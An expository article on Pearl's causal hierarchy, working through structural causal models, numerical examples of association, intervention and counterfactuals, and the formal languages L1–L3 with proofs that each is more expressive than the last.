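# Pearl's causal hierarchy as three probabilistic logics: association, intervention and counterfactuals

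## Structural causal models and the three kinds of question

Pearl's causal hierarchy, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, or rungs. The first rung, association, is about how observing one thing affects the probability of another. The second, intervention, is about what would happen if somebody acted on the world. The third, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened had things gone differently.

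*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) illustrates the three kinds of question with aspirin. In the first case, someone has taken an aspirin after dinner and wonders whether they will wake up with a headache. Ordinary statistics can answer this by counting headaches among people of similar age and habits who also took one. In the second, someone is deciding whether to take an aspirin now. Counting past cases is less obviously the right method here, because the people in the records took aspirin for their own reasons, such as family advice or time pressure, and those reasons play no part in a fresh decision. In the third, someone's headache went away after an aspirin, and they wonder whether it would have gone anyway. They can't test this by withholding the aspirin, because they have already taken it.

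The classification predates the aspirin example. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of *Causality* (first published in 2000), Pearl (2009) compares three queries about whether a pavement is slippery. The first asks whether it is slippery if we find the sprinkler off, and the second whether it is slippery if we make sure the sprinkler is off. The third asks whether it would have been slippery had the sprinkler been off, given that the sprinkler is on and the pavement is not slippery. He ranks the queries by how much knowledge they require. Prediction requires a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of values. Intervention also requires causal structure. Counterfactuals require some information about the mechanisms themselves, or about the factors that the model leaves out. Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book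 of Why* (2018) presented the scheme to general readers as the Ladder of Causation, with seeing, doing and imagining as its rungs.

Interventional questions are often described as forward-looking and counterfactual questions as backward-looking, as in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026). This is a good rule of thumb, though an example below is an exception.

### Structural causal models

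To say exactly what these questions mean, one needs a kind of model in which all of them have answers. Pearl's choice is the structural causal model (SCM), which has four parts:

- a set V of endogenous variables, the ones under study;
- a set U of exogenous variables, background factors that feed into the others and that the model does not explain;
- one function for each endogenous variable, which yields its value from the values of other variables;
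- a probability distribution P(U) over the background factors.

A background setting u is one complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables. In a medical example, u can be thought of as everything about a patient that affects the outcome and that the equations don't determine.

All the randomness in such a model comes from P(U). Once u is fixed, the equations determine the values of all the other variables. Pearl acknowledges that this view of nature, which he attributes to Laplace, is old-fashioned, but he defends it on three grounds. Deterministic equations with random inputs can reproduce any model whose mechanisms are random. They also fit human intuition better. Finally, some everyday notions, such as the probability that one event happened because of another, cannot be defined in a model made only of conditional probabilities.

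The equations in an SCM are assignments, so they have a direction. In algebra, y = 2x and x = y/2 are the same equation. In an SCM, Y := 2X means that X determines Y, and replacing it with X := Y/2 gives a different model.

The equations may have several solutions or none. If X and Y take values 0 and 1, the pair X := Y, Y := X has two solutions, and the pair X := Y, Y := 1 − X has none. Ibeling and Icard (2020) therefore keep to recursive models in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, the paper that turned the rungs into formal languages. A model is recursive if its endogenous variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones and on the background. One can then compute the values in order, so each background setting has exactly one solution. Recursiveness is sufficient but not necessary for unique solutions, and it rules out Pearl's own textbook example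 of supply and demand, where price and quantity depend on each other. The restriction is still the usual one. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025), for instance, starts from the same four-part recursive model.

An intervention that sets X to the value x replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves every other equation and P(U) unchanged. The usual notation is do(X=x); logicians also write [X=x]. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to work in economics by Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and by Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who in 1960 spoke of "wiping out" an equation.

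Leaving the other equations unchanged is a substantive assumption. If a government fixes the price of a good, we remove the equation for the price and keep the one for demand, but consumers may anticipate the price control and start hoarding, which would change demand. Pearl answers that such a case needs a richer model whose equations include the consumers' expectations. That seems fair, though it makes whoever builds the model responsible for including them.

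The potential response Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes in background setting u when X is fixed at x. Statisticians will recognise the notation from the potential-outcomes tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) review that tradition alongside structural equations and causal graphs in *Causal Inference*. Pearl stresses that potential outcomes are the starting point in the Neyman–Rubin tradition, whereas in an SCM they follow from the equations.

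### Three calculations from one model

Given a fully specified SCM, we can compute a probability at any of the three rungs by adding up the probabilities of background settings. The rungs differ in which settings we include.

For association, solve the equations as they stand:

P(Y=y) = the sum of P(u) over all u with Y(u) = y.

For intervention, first replace the equation for X and then do the same with the altered model:

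P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = the sum of P(u) over all u with Y_x(u) = y.

For counterfactuals, make as many altered copies of the model as the question mentions, run every copy on the same u, and count u only if it gives the right result in all of them:

P(Y_x=y, Z_w=z) = the sum of P(u) over all u with Y_x(u) = y and Z_w(u) = z.

One of the copies may be the original model with nothing replaced, which is how facts about what actually happened enter a counterfactual. Conditional probabilities are ratios of these sums, as usual.

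Bareinboim and colleagues show the difference between the first two recipes with a pair of dice. The background setting is the roll, so there are 36 settings with probability 1/36 each. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y the first die minus the second. Y is 0 for the six doubles, so P(Y=0) = 1/6. If an observer learns that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1. If somebody instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, this replaces the equation for X but doesn't change the dice, so P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) is still 1/6.

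The third recipe depends on keeping the same u in the altered copy, as an example from Pearl and Mackenzie shows. A court orders an execution, a captain passes on the signal, and two soldiers, A and B, both fire. Either shot is fatal. Given that the prisoner is dead, would he be alive if A had not fired? We infer from the death that the court gave the order. If we keep that order and change only A's behaviour, B still fires and the prisoner still dies. If we drew a new background u for the altered copy, there might be no order at all, and the answer would no longer be about this prisoner's case.

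### The treatment example

The example that Bareinboim and colleagues carry through all three rungs has three endogenous variables, each with values 0 and 1. X is a drug (1 if the patient takes it), Y is survival, and Z is a symptom, high blood pressure. There are four independent background factors. U_r says whether the patient has a natural resistance to the disease, and U_z, U_x and U_y stand for other influences on the symptom, the prescription and survival. Their probabilities are P(U_r=1) = 0.25, P(U_z=1) = 0.95, P(U_x=1) = 0.9 and P(U_y=1) = 0.7. The equations are:

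- Z := 1 if U_r = 1 and U_z = 1; otherwise 0.
- X := 1 if Z = 1 and U_x = 1, or if Z = 0 and U_x = 0; otherwise 0.
- Y := 1 if X = 1 and U_r = 1, or if X = 0, U_r = 1 and U_y = 1, or if X = 0, U_r = 0 and U_y = 0; otherwise 0.

Only resistant people show the symptom, and nearly all of them do. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and to 10% of those without it. A resistant patient always survives with the drug and survives with probability 0.7 without it. A patient who is not resistant always dies with the drug and survives with probability 0.3 without it.

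Four binary factors make sixteen background settings. For present purposes they boil down to four groups of patients.

| Group | Share of population | Survival as things are | Survival if everyone takes the drug | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant, treated | 0.215 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Resistant, untreated | 0.035 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Not resistant, treated | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
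| Not resistant, untreated | 0.675 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

We start with seeing. Treated patients make up 0.215 + 0.075 = 0.29 of the population and treated survivors 0.215, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.215/0.29 = 0.7414. Untreated patients make up 0.71 of the population and untreated survivors 0.035 × 0.7 + 0.675 × 0.3 = 0.227, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.227/0.71 = 0.3197. Patients who take the drug survive more than twice as often as patients who do not.

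If a health official gives the drug to everyone, the equation for X becomes X := 1. The resistant quarter of the population survives and everyone else dies, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.25. If the official withholds the drug from everyone, the survival rate is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. In the records, survival is 42 percentage points higher among people who took the drug, but giving it to everyone would leave survival 15 points lower than giving it to no one.

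The two comparisons give opposite results because they compare different groups of people. The doctors prescribe by the symptom, which is a sign of resistance, so about 74% of the treated are resistant, against about 5% of the untreated. The comparison in the records is therefore between a mostly resistant group that took the drug and a mostly non-resistant group that didn't, and resistant people survive more often whether or not they take it. The intervention compares the whole population with the drug to the same population without it. The drug raises survival by 30 percentage points in a quarter of the population and lowers it by 30 in the other three quarters, for the net loss of 15.

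The third rung concerns individual patients. An example is the probability that a patient who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it, written P(Y_{X=1}=1 | X=0, Y=0). This involves both the original model (no drug, death) and an altered copy (drug, survival). The untreated dead make up 0.71 − 0.227 = 0.483 of the population. Only the resistant among them would have lived with the drug, and they make up 0.035 × 0.3 = 0.0105 of the population. The probability is therefore 0.0105/0.483 = 0.0217, or about one in fifty.

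Pearl describes the same calculation as three steps. Abduction updates the probabilities of the background settings using the evidence. For example, once we know that a patient went untreated and died, the chance that the patient was resistant falls from 0.25 to 0.0217. Action replaces the equation for X. Prediction solves the altered model with the updated probabilities.

A similar sum shows that only 10.79% of the untreated patients who survived would also have survived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors knew what they were doing. In the model, the doctors did reasonably well. Actual survival is 0.442, higher than it would have been from treating everyone or treating no one, though treating exactly the resistant patients would have raised it to 0.475. Of the treated patients who died, 30% would have lived without the drug.

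The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), another third-rung quantity used later, is the probability that a patient would survive with the treatment and would not survive without it. This is true of resistant patients with U_y = 0, so the PNS is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The probability of the reverse case, in which the drug would kill a patient who would live without it, is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. Subtracting this from the PNS gives the average effect of −0.15. The PNS belongs to the third rung because it is a joint probability of the same patient's responses to two incompatible treatments. It does not depend on anything that has already happened, so the forward-and-backward distinction is only a rule of thumb.

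Some statisticians, including Philip Dawid, have dismissed such quantities as metaphysical because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The calculation shows that anyone who accepts an SCM as a description of the situation must also accept a definite value for every counterfactual. This does not refute the sceptics, since they can still reject the SCM.

### Why give each rung a logic

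The treatment model yielded answers on all three rungs from the same information, so the difference between the rungs is not in the models. Bareinboim and colleagues, like Ibeling and Icard before them, place it in the language used to ask the questions, which is why logic can be used to study it.

A formal logic has a syntax, meaning rules for which strings of symbols count as sentences, and a semantics, meaning rules for when a sentence is true in a model. Here the models are SCMs, and the sentences are comparisons between probabilities, alone or combined with "and", "or" and "not". We determine whether a sentence is true in an SCM by computing each probability in it with the recipes above, then checking the comparisons and applying the connectives. In the treatment model, the sentence P(Y=1 | X=1) > P(Y=1 | X=0) is true, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) > P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is false. A model's theory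 at a given rung is the set of all sentences in that rung's language that are true in the model.

A sentence is satisfiable if it is true in at least one model, and valid if it is true in all of them. Both sentences about the drug are satisfiable, but neither is valid, because both are false in a model where the drug does nothing and doctors give it out at random. The sentence P(X=1 | do(X=1)) = 1 is valid, because setting X to 1 makes X equal to 1 in every model.

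Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model in which the premises are all true. A single counterexample is enough to rule out entailment, so the treatment model proves that the first sentence about the drug does not entail the second. A finite set of premises entails a conclusion exactly when no model makes the premises all true and the conclusion false, so a method for testing satisfiability can also test entailment.

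Some statements about association do entail statements about intervention. Forcing the drug on patients who would have taken it anyway changes nothing for them, so their recorded outcomes are also their outcomes under the official's policy of giving it to everyone. Under that policy, at least P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.215 of the population survives and at least P(X=1, Y=0) = 0.075 dies, so the survival rate lies between 0.215 and 0.925. The true value, 0.25, is in that range, but so are values that would mean the drug is highly effective.

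Ibeling and Icard want a separate language for each rung, with all three interpreted over the same models, because this turns several loose questions about the hierarchy into mathematical ones. These include whether a higher rung's language is more expressive than a lower one's, whether a short list of axioms yields every valid sentence, and how much computation it takes to decide whether a sentence is satisfiable. Defining the languages matters most for negative results. To prove that no statement about associations is equivalent to a given claim about an intervention, one has to rule out every such statement, which requires an exact definition of what counts as one.

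## The three languages and what their sentences mean

Ibeling and Icard build their languages from events, such as "the patient takes the drug and recovers", which are true or false of a single patient. They do arithmetic on the probabilities of these events, compare the results, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". L1, L2 and L3 differ only in which events may appear inside P( ).

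### Events

The smallest event is an atom V=v, where V is an endogenous variable and v one of its values. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The grammar has four kinds of expression:

- A proposition is an atom or anything built from atoms with the three connectives, such as X=1 ∧ ¬(Y=0).
- An intervention is an atom, several atoms joined by ∧, or the symbol ⊤, which stands for changing nothing.
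- A conditional [α]β consists of an intervention α and a proposition β. It means that β would hold if α were brought about.
- A Boolean combination of conditionals is anything built from conditionals with the three connectives.

The events of L1 are the propositions, those of L2 are the single conditionals, and those of L3 are the Boolean combinations of conditionals.

Interventions can't contain "or" or "not" because an intervention replaces an equation with a constant, and "set X to 1 or 2" doesn't specify which constant. The proposition β only describes the result, so it can be as complicated as one likes, except that it can't contain another conditional. This restriction doesn't reduce what the language can express. Setting X to 1 and then Z to 0 yields the same equations as setting both at once, so [X=1 ∧ Z=0] Y=1 expresses the nested conditional.

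A plain proposition such as Y=1 is not strictly an event of L2, but Ibeling and Icard treat it as shorthand for [⊤] Y=1, the conditional with the empty intervention. With that convention, each language contains the one below it.

Some Boolean combinations of conditionals are equivalent to a single conditional. Once we fix the background setting and the intervention, the equations have exactly one solution, so β is either true or false in it. Hence ¬[α]β is equivalent to [α]¬β, and [α]β ∧ [α]γ is equivalent to [α](β ∧ γ). An event needs L3 only if it combines different interventions, as in [X=1] Y=1 ∧ [X=0] Y=0. Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, identify this as the key difference between L2 and L3, because an event of L2 involves one set of equations and an event of L3 can involve several.

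### From events to sentences

A term is a polynomial built by addition, multiplication and change of sign from probabilities P(ε), where ε is an event of the given language. A sentence is an inequality t₁ ≥ t₂ between two terms, or a Boolean combination of such inequalities.

The grammar has no symbols for numbers, but probabilities can represent them. The probability of an event that is certain serves as 1, and the probability of a contradiction, such as X=0 ∧ X=1, serves as 0. Then 2 is 1 + 1, and multiplying both sides of an inequality by a common denominator removes fractions. An equation is a pair of inequalities, one in each direction, and t₁ > t₂ is the negation of t₂ ≥ t₁.

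The connectives now occur in two places, inside P( ) and between inequalities, and the difference matters. For a fair coin, P(X=0 ∨ X=1) = 1 is true, because the coin is sure to land one way or the other. But P(X=0) = 1 ∨ P(X=1) = 1 is false, because neither side is certain. The border between L2 and L3 depends on the same distinction. Compare:

P([X=1] Y=1) = 1/2 ∧ P([X=0] Y=0) = 1/2

P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ [X=0] Y=0) = 1/2

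The upper sentence belongs to L2 and means that half the patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and half would not recover if nobody took it. The lower sentence belongs to L3 and means that the same patients, half the population, would recover with the drug and would not recover without it.

None of the three languages has symbols for the equations or the background factors, so one cannot write "X appears in the equation for Y" in any of them. Their sentences describe only the probabilities that result from the equations.

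Other papers use slightly different grammars. Bareinboim and colleagues allow only conjunctions inside P( ). This does not really restrict the language when variables have finitely many values, because the probability of a disjunction is a sum of probabilities of conjunctions. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) uses events of the form "the value of Y lies in a given set". *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* uses lists of inequalities that must all hold, so it leaves out "or" and "not" between inequalities.

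### When a sentence is true

The truth definition follows the same order as the grammar.

1. An atom V=v holds at a background setting u if V has the value v when we solve the equations at u. The connectives work as usual.
2. A conditional [α]β holds at u if β holds at u after we replace the equations of the variables in α with the constants that α gives.
3. The value of P(ε) is the total probability of the background settings at which ε holds.
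4. The value of a larger term follows by arithmetic. An inequality is true if the two values compare as stated, and the connectives again work as usual.

So events are true or false at a background setting, while sentences are true or false in a whole model.

If there are infinitely many background settings, a probability measure replaces the total in step 3, and Ibeling and Icard admit only models in which every event has a probability. This matters little when there are finitely many endogenous variables, each with finitely many values. Background settings that produce the same values under every intervention are then interchangeable, and there are only finitely many patterns of such values, so a model with finitely many settings can always replace the original.

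A model from Dörfler and colleagues is small enough to show every step. Z is pneumonia, X is a drug, and Y is recovery, with Y=0 meaning death. The three background factors are independent, with P(U₁=1) = 0.75, P(U₂=1) = 0.8 and P(U₃=1) = 0.4. The equations are:

- Z := 1 − U₁.
- X := 1 if Z = 0 and U₂ = 1; otherwise 0.
- Y := 1 − U₃ if U₁ = 0 and X = 1; otherwise U₃.

In this clinic, only patients without pneumonia get the drug, and it makes no difference to them. The drug would save the 60% of pneumonia patients who die without it and kill the 40% who recover without it.

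| U₁, U₂, U₃ | P(u) | X=1 | Y=1 | [X=1] Y=1 | [X=0] Y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.03 | no | no | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.02 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.12 | no | no | yes | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.08 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.09 | no | no | no | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.06 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.36 | yes | no | no | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.24 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

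Adding the rows marked "yes" gives P([X=1] Y=1) = 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.45 and P([X=0] Y=1) = 0.40. The event [X=1] Y=1 ∧ [X=0] Y=0 holds in rows (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so its probability is 0.15.

### Two older logics combined

Both halves of this construction existed before 2020. The probabilistic half goes back to Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo, who in 1990 published a logic whose sentences are Boolean combinations of inequalities between sums of probabilities. They then added products to handle conditional probabilities. L1 is essentially their language with products, except that its variables can have more than two values. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, find polynomial terms of this kind in 1966 work by Dana Scott and Peter Krauss.

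The causal half comes from David Galles and Pearl (1998) and from Halpern (2000), who studied the logic of structural equations without probabilities. In such a logic, [X=1] Y=1 is either true or false once the equations and the background are given. The square brackets come from dynamic logic, which is used to reason about what programs do. The philosopher David Lewis, who wrote the 1973 classic on such conditionals, *Counterfactuals*, would instead have put a special arrow between X=1 and Y=1.

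Ibeling and Icard put causal formulas inside the P( ) of the probability logic. This works because a causal formula is true or false at each background setting, and an SCM includes a probability distribution over those settings. Their division into three rungs loosely follows Shpitser and Pearl, who sorted causal queries by the kind of distribution needed to answer them. Ibeling and Icard describe their paper as apparently the first systematic study of probabilistic counterfactuals, though Mossé and colleagues point to related work from 2002 by Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz.

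### Sample sentences

We can now write some familiar statements in the three languages and check them in the clinic model. If X and Y are two-valued, they are independent exactly when

P(X=1 ∧ Y=1) = P(X=1) · P(Y=1).

Bareinboim and colleagues write out an equation for each of the four combinations of values, but for two-valued variables any one of these equations implies the rest. The sentence is in L1, and it is true in the clinic, where 0.24 = 0.6 × 0.4. It also shows why the languages need products.

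Conditional probabilities are not part of the grammar, but one can remove them by multiplying out the denominators. The statement P(Y=1 | X=1) ≥ 1/2 becomes

(1 + 1) · P(X=1 ∧ Y=1) ≥ P(X=1).

This is false in the clinic, since 0.48 is less than 0.6. If a sentence compares two conditional probabilities, we multiply by both denominators. "Patients who take the drug recover more often than patients who do not" becomes

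P(X=1 ∧ Y=1) · P(X=0) > P(X=0 ∧ Y=1) · P(X=1).

In the treatment example from the previous section, where Y is survival, the two sides are 0.153 and 0.066, so the sentence is true. In the clinic, both sides are 0.096, so the sentence is false.

A typical L2 sentence is P([X=1] Y=1) > P([X=0] Y=1), which means that the drug has a positive average effect. It is true in the clinic, where the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, even though the drug and recovery are independent in the records. The sentence 20 · P([X=1] Y=1) = 20 · P([X=0] Y=1) + 1 means that the effect is exactly 1/20.

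An L2 sentence can also combine interventions with plain associations. An important example is the adjustment formula, which equates the result of an intervention with an average over the values of a third variable Z:

P([X=1] Y=1) = P(Y=1 | X=1 ∧ Z=0) · P(Z=0) + P(Y=1 | X=1 ∧ Z=1) · P(Z=1).

This equation is not valid, but it is true in the treatment example if Z is high blood pressure. Its right-hand side is 0.0164 × 0.7625 + 1 × 0.2375 ≈ 0.25, the survival rate if everyone takes the drug.

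In the clinic, the adjustment formula conditions on an event with probability 0, because no patient with pneumonia takes the drug. Papers treat this case differently, and the choice affects whether the sentence is true. Mossé and colleagues set such a conditional probability to 1, which makes the right-hand side 0.55 and the sentence false. Dörfler and colleagues leave it undefined. If we multiply out the denominators instead, both sides become 0 and the sentence is true. It is safest to add the condition P(X=1 ∧ Z=1) > 0 to the sentence.

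The PNS is the L3 term P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ [X=0] Y=0), whose value in the clinic we have already computed as 0.15. L3 sentences can also relate the PNS to quantities from lower rungs. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a lower bound, which states that the PNS is at least P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0). After multiplying out, this is

PNS · P(X=1) · P(X=0) + P(X=0 ∧ Y=1) · P(X=1) ≥ P(X=1 ∧ Y=1) · P(X=0).

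The bound follows only under extra assumptions. It is true in the clinic, where the right side of the original inequality is 0, but false in the treatment example, where the PNS is 0.075 and the recorded survival rates differ by 0.42.

### Conditioning before and after an action

To rewrite P(A | B) we need the probability of A ∧ B, so A ∧ B must be an event of the language. It always is in L1, but in L2 this depends on whether we observe B in the actual world or in the world after the intervention.

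Suppose Z is nausea, a possible side effect of a drug. The expression P(Y=1 | do(X=1), Z=1) is the recovery rate among those who feel sick once everyone has taken the drug. By convention the do( ) applies on both sides of the bar, so in bracket notation this is P([X=1] Y=1 | [X=1] Z=1). Both events involve the same intervention, and they merge into one conditional. The claim that the rate is at least 1/2 becomes

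2 · P([X=1] (Y=1 ∧ Z=1)) ≥ P([X=1] Z=1),

which is in L2. To estimate the rate, one could give the drug to a random sample of people and count recoveries among those who feel sick.

In the similar-looking P([X=1] Y=1 | Z=1), the condition picks out the people who actually feel sick, whether or not they took the drug. We then ask how those people would have fared with it. Rewriting this without conditional probability would require the probability of Z=1 ∧ [X=1] Y=1, which combines the empty intervention with [X=1], so it is in L3. Ibeling and Icard show that allowing even these conjunctions of an actual fact with one conditional would make L2 more expressive.

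Moving the condition to the other side of the action does not help, because it changes the question. In the clinic, 24% of the population went untreated and died. Patients in this group who would have recovered with the drug make up 15% of the population, or 62.5% of the group. If we put the condition "untreated and died" after the intervention, we get [X=1] (X=0 ∧ Y=0), which no patient can satisfy because the intervention treats everyone.

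There are exceptions, in which an expression that looks like L3 has an equivalent in L2. One is P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ X=0), the proportion of patients who went untreated but would have recovered with the drug. For patients who took the drug anyway, the intervention changes nothing. So we can subtract their recoveries from the total, provided X has only two values:

P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ X=0) = P([X=1] Y=1) − P(X=1 ∧ Y=1).

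In the clinic this is 0.45 − 0.24 = 0.21, which agrees with the table. If X had three values, the subtraction would give only the total for the other two. It also fails if we condition on the patient's actual outcome as well, as with the untreated patients who died.

The border between L2 and L3 therefore separates kinds of expression, and experiments can measure some quantities on the L3 side. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, by Yang and Bareinboim, studies counterfactual quantities that researchers can measure with a special kind of randomised experiment.

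### Nested counterfactuals

Some causal questions seem to need more than L3. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, use the example of exercise (X), cholesterol (M) and heart disease (Y). Exercise can affect heart disease by changing cholesterol, and it can also affect it in other ways. To isolate the indirect effect, which goes through cholesterol, we want to let people exercise but give each person the cholesterol level they would have had without exercise. If X=1 means exercising, we can write the resulting value of Y as Y_{X=1, M_{X=0}}. This is a nested counterfactual, since the potential response M_{X=0} supplies the value for an intervention on M. The indirect effect is

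P(Y_{X=1}=1) − P(Y_{X=1, M_{X=0}}=1).

The grammar of L3 has no direct way to write the term on the right. An intervention in square brackets sets a variable to the same constant for everyone, while here the value of M differs from person to person. Correa and colleagues define the term by replacing the equation for M with the function that maps each background setting u to M_{X=0}(u).

They then prove that one can always remove the nesting. If M is 1 for high cholesterol and 0 for low, the translation is

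P(Y_{X=1, M_{X=0}}=1) = P([X=1 ∧ M=0] Y=1 ∧ [X=0] M=0) + P([X=1 ∧ M=1] Y=1 ∧ [X=0] M=1).

The proof sorts people by the cholesterol level they would have without exercise. If someone's level would be high, the nested counterfactual is true of them exactly when they would get heart disease if they exercised and their cholesterol were fixed at high. The last term counts them in exactly that case, and the term with M=0 never counts them, because [X=0] M=0 is false of them. For someone whose level would be low, the two terms swap roles. Together, the two terms therefore count each person once if the nested counterfactual is true of them, and otherwise not at all.

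The inner and outer parts must share one background setting, as with other counterfactuals, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) emphasises this. The translation also needs L3 because each term combines two different interventions. It has one term for each value of M, so it grows long when many variables lie between cause and effect.

The same method removes deeper nesting one layer at a time. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that for every sentence with nested counterfactuals, some L3 sentence is true in exactly the same models. Nested counterfactuals are therefore a useful shorthand, but they do not make L3 more expressive. The grammar alone does not show whether L2 is more expressive than L1, or L3 than L2, because a new form of expression may be translatable into the old ones.

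## What each language can say that the one below cannot

Two sentences are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same models. Mossé and colleagues call one language at least as expressive as another if every sentence of the second has an equivalent in the first. The first is strictly more expressive if, in addition, some sentence of it has no equivalent in the second. Adding symbols to a language doesn't always make it more expressive. For example, L3 with nested counterfactuals is no more expressive than L3 without them.

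Each language contains the one below it, so to show that it is more expressive, we only need a sentence that has no equivalent in the lower language. The usual method is to find two models in which exactly the same lower-language sentences are true, but some sentence of the higher language is true in only one. That sentence has no equivalent in the lower language, because an equivalent would also be true in only one of the models.

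Two models have the same L1 theory if they have the same joint distribution over the endogenous variables, because that distribution fixes the probability of every L1 event, and therefore the value of every polynomial in those probabilities and the truth of every L1 sentence. They also have the same L2 theory if their joint distributions match under every intervention, including the empty one.

### Three models built from two coins

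Bareinboim and colleagues prove both separations with three small models, adapted from an example of Pearl's. In each, the background variables U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coins. X is a treatment (1 if the patient gets it) and Y is survival.

- Model A: X := U₁, and Y := U₂.
- Model B: X := 1 if U₁ = U₂, otherwise 0. Y := 1 if U₁ = 1, or if X = 1 and U₂ = 1; otherwise 0.
- Model C: X := U₁. Y := U₂ if X = 1, and Y := 1 − U₂ if X = 0.

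The treatment does nothing in model A. In model B it saves some patients and harms none. In model C it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Each row of the table has probability 1/4. Each cell gives the actual values of X and Y in words, followed in brackets by how the patient would fare with and without the treatment.

| U₁, U₂ | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | untreated, dies (dies either way) | treated, dies (dies either way) | untreated, lives (lives only if untreated) |
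| 0, 1 | untreated, lives (lives either way) | untreated, dies (lives only if treated) | untreated, dies (lives only if treated) |
| 1, 0 | treated, dies (dies either way) | untreated, lives (lives either way) | treated, dies (lives only if untreated) |
| 1, 1 | treated, lives (lives either way) | treated, lives (lives either way) | treated, lives (lives only if treated) |

In every model, each of the four pairs of values for X and Y occurs in exactly one row, so each has probability 1/4. All three models therefore have the same L1 theory. In the records, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive.

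Models A and B separate L2 from L1. If everyone gets the treatment, half the patients survive in model A and three quarters in model B. The L2 sentence P([X=1] Y=1) = 3/4 is false in A and true in B, so no L1 sentence is equivalent to it. The benefit doesn't appear in model B's records because the only patients the treatment would save, those with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, never get it, and the patients who do get it would have had the same outcome without it.

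Models A and C separate L3 from L2. In both models, Y is a fair coin when we set X to either value, and X is a fair coin when we set Y to either value. Setting both variables fixes both values. The two models therefore agree under every intervention and have the same L2 theory. Consider a patient who got the treatment and died, which happens only in the row with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. Without the treatment, this patient would still have died in model A but would have lived in model C. So P([X=0] Y=1 | X=1 ∧ Y=0) is 0 in A and 1 in C, and no L2 sentence can express that difference.

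Ibeling and Icard separate L2 from L1 with an even simpler pair of models, each using a single fair coin U. In one model X := U and Y := X, and in the other Y := U and X := Y. X and Y are always equal in both models, so the records don't show which one copies the other. But P([X=1] Y=1) is 1 in the first model and 1/2 in the second.

This trick also works without perfect correlation. Bareinboim and colleagues also reverse a noisy chain in which X influences Z and Z influences Y. If each link flips the value with probability 0.1, the chain and its reversal have the same joint distribution, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.82 in the original and 0.5 in the reversal.

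The number of models that share a lower-rung theory can grow rapidly with the number of variables. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) arranges n variables in a tree, where the root is a coin flip and every other variable copies the one above it. All such trees have the same L1 theory, because the variables are always all 0 or all 1. Their L2 theories all differ, because forcing a variable to 0 also forces everything below it to 0 and leaves the rest random. There are nⁿ⁻¹ of these trees, which gives the pair from Ibeling and Icard for two variables and a billion trees for ten.

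Emadi does the same for L3 with many separate input-output pairs. In each pair, the output either ignores the input, as in model A, or flips with it, much as in model C. With 30 such pairs, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) models that share an L2 theory but all differ in L3. Identifying one of them takes about 30 bits of information beyond the results of all possible interventions.

### What L1 and L2 are for

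L1 is the language of ordinary statistics. Its sentences can state, for example, that X and Y are independent among patients with the same value of Z:

P(X=x ∧ Y=y ∧ Z=z) · P(Z=z) = P(X=x ∧ Z=z) · P(Y=y ∧ Z=z), for all values x, y and z.

A language without probabilities could not replace this, since it could only describe which combinations of values are possible.

L1 also covers Bayesian updating, which is the revision of a probability in the light of evidence:

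P(Z=1 | X=1) = P(X=1 | Z=1) · P(Z=1) / P(X=1).

In the treatment example with high blood pressure (Z), the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.2375 / 0.29 ≈ 0.74. Learning that a patient took the drug therefore raises the probability of high blood pressure from 24% to 74%.

The most common use of L2 is to state the average causal effect,

P([X=1] Y=1) − P([X=0] Y=1).

The average effect is 0 in model A and 1/4 in model B. Every L1 term has the same value in both models, so no formula built from L1 terms can equal the average effect in every model.

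L2 can also state that the relation between X and Y is confounded, in the sense that the survival rate among treated patients differs from the rate we would get by treating everyone. After multiplying out the conditional probability, this becomes

P(X=1 ∧ Y=1) ≠ P([X=1] Y=1) · P(X=1).

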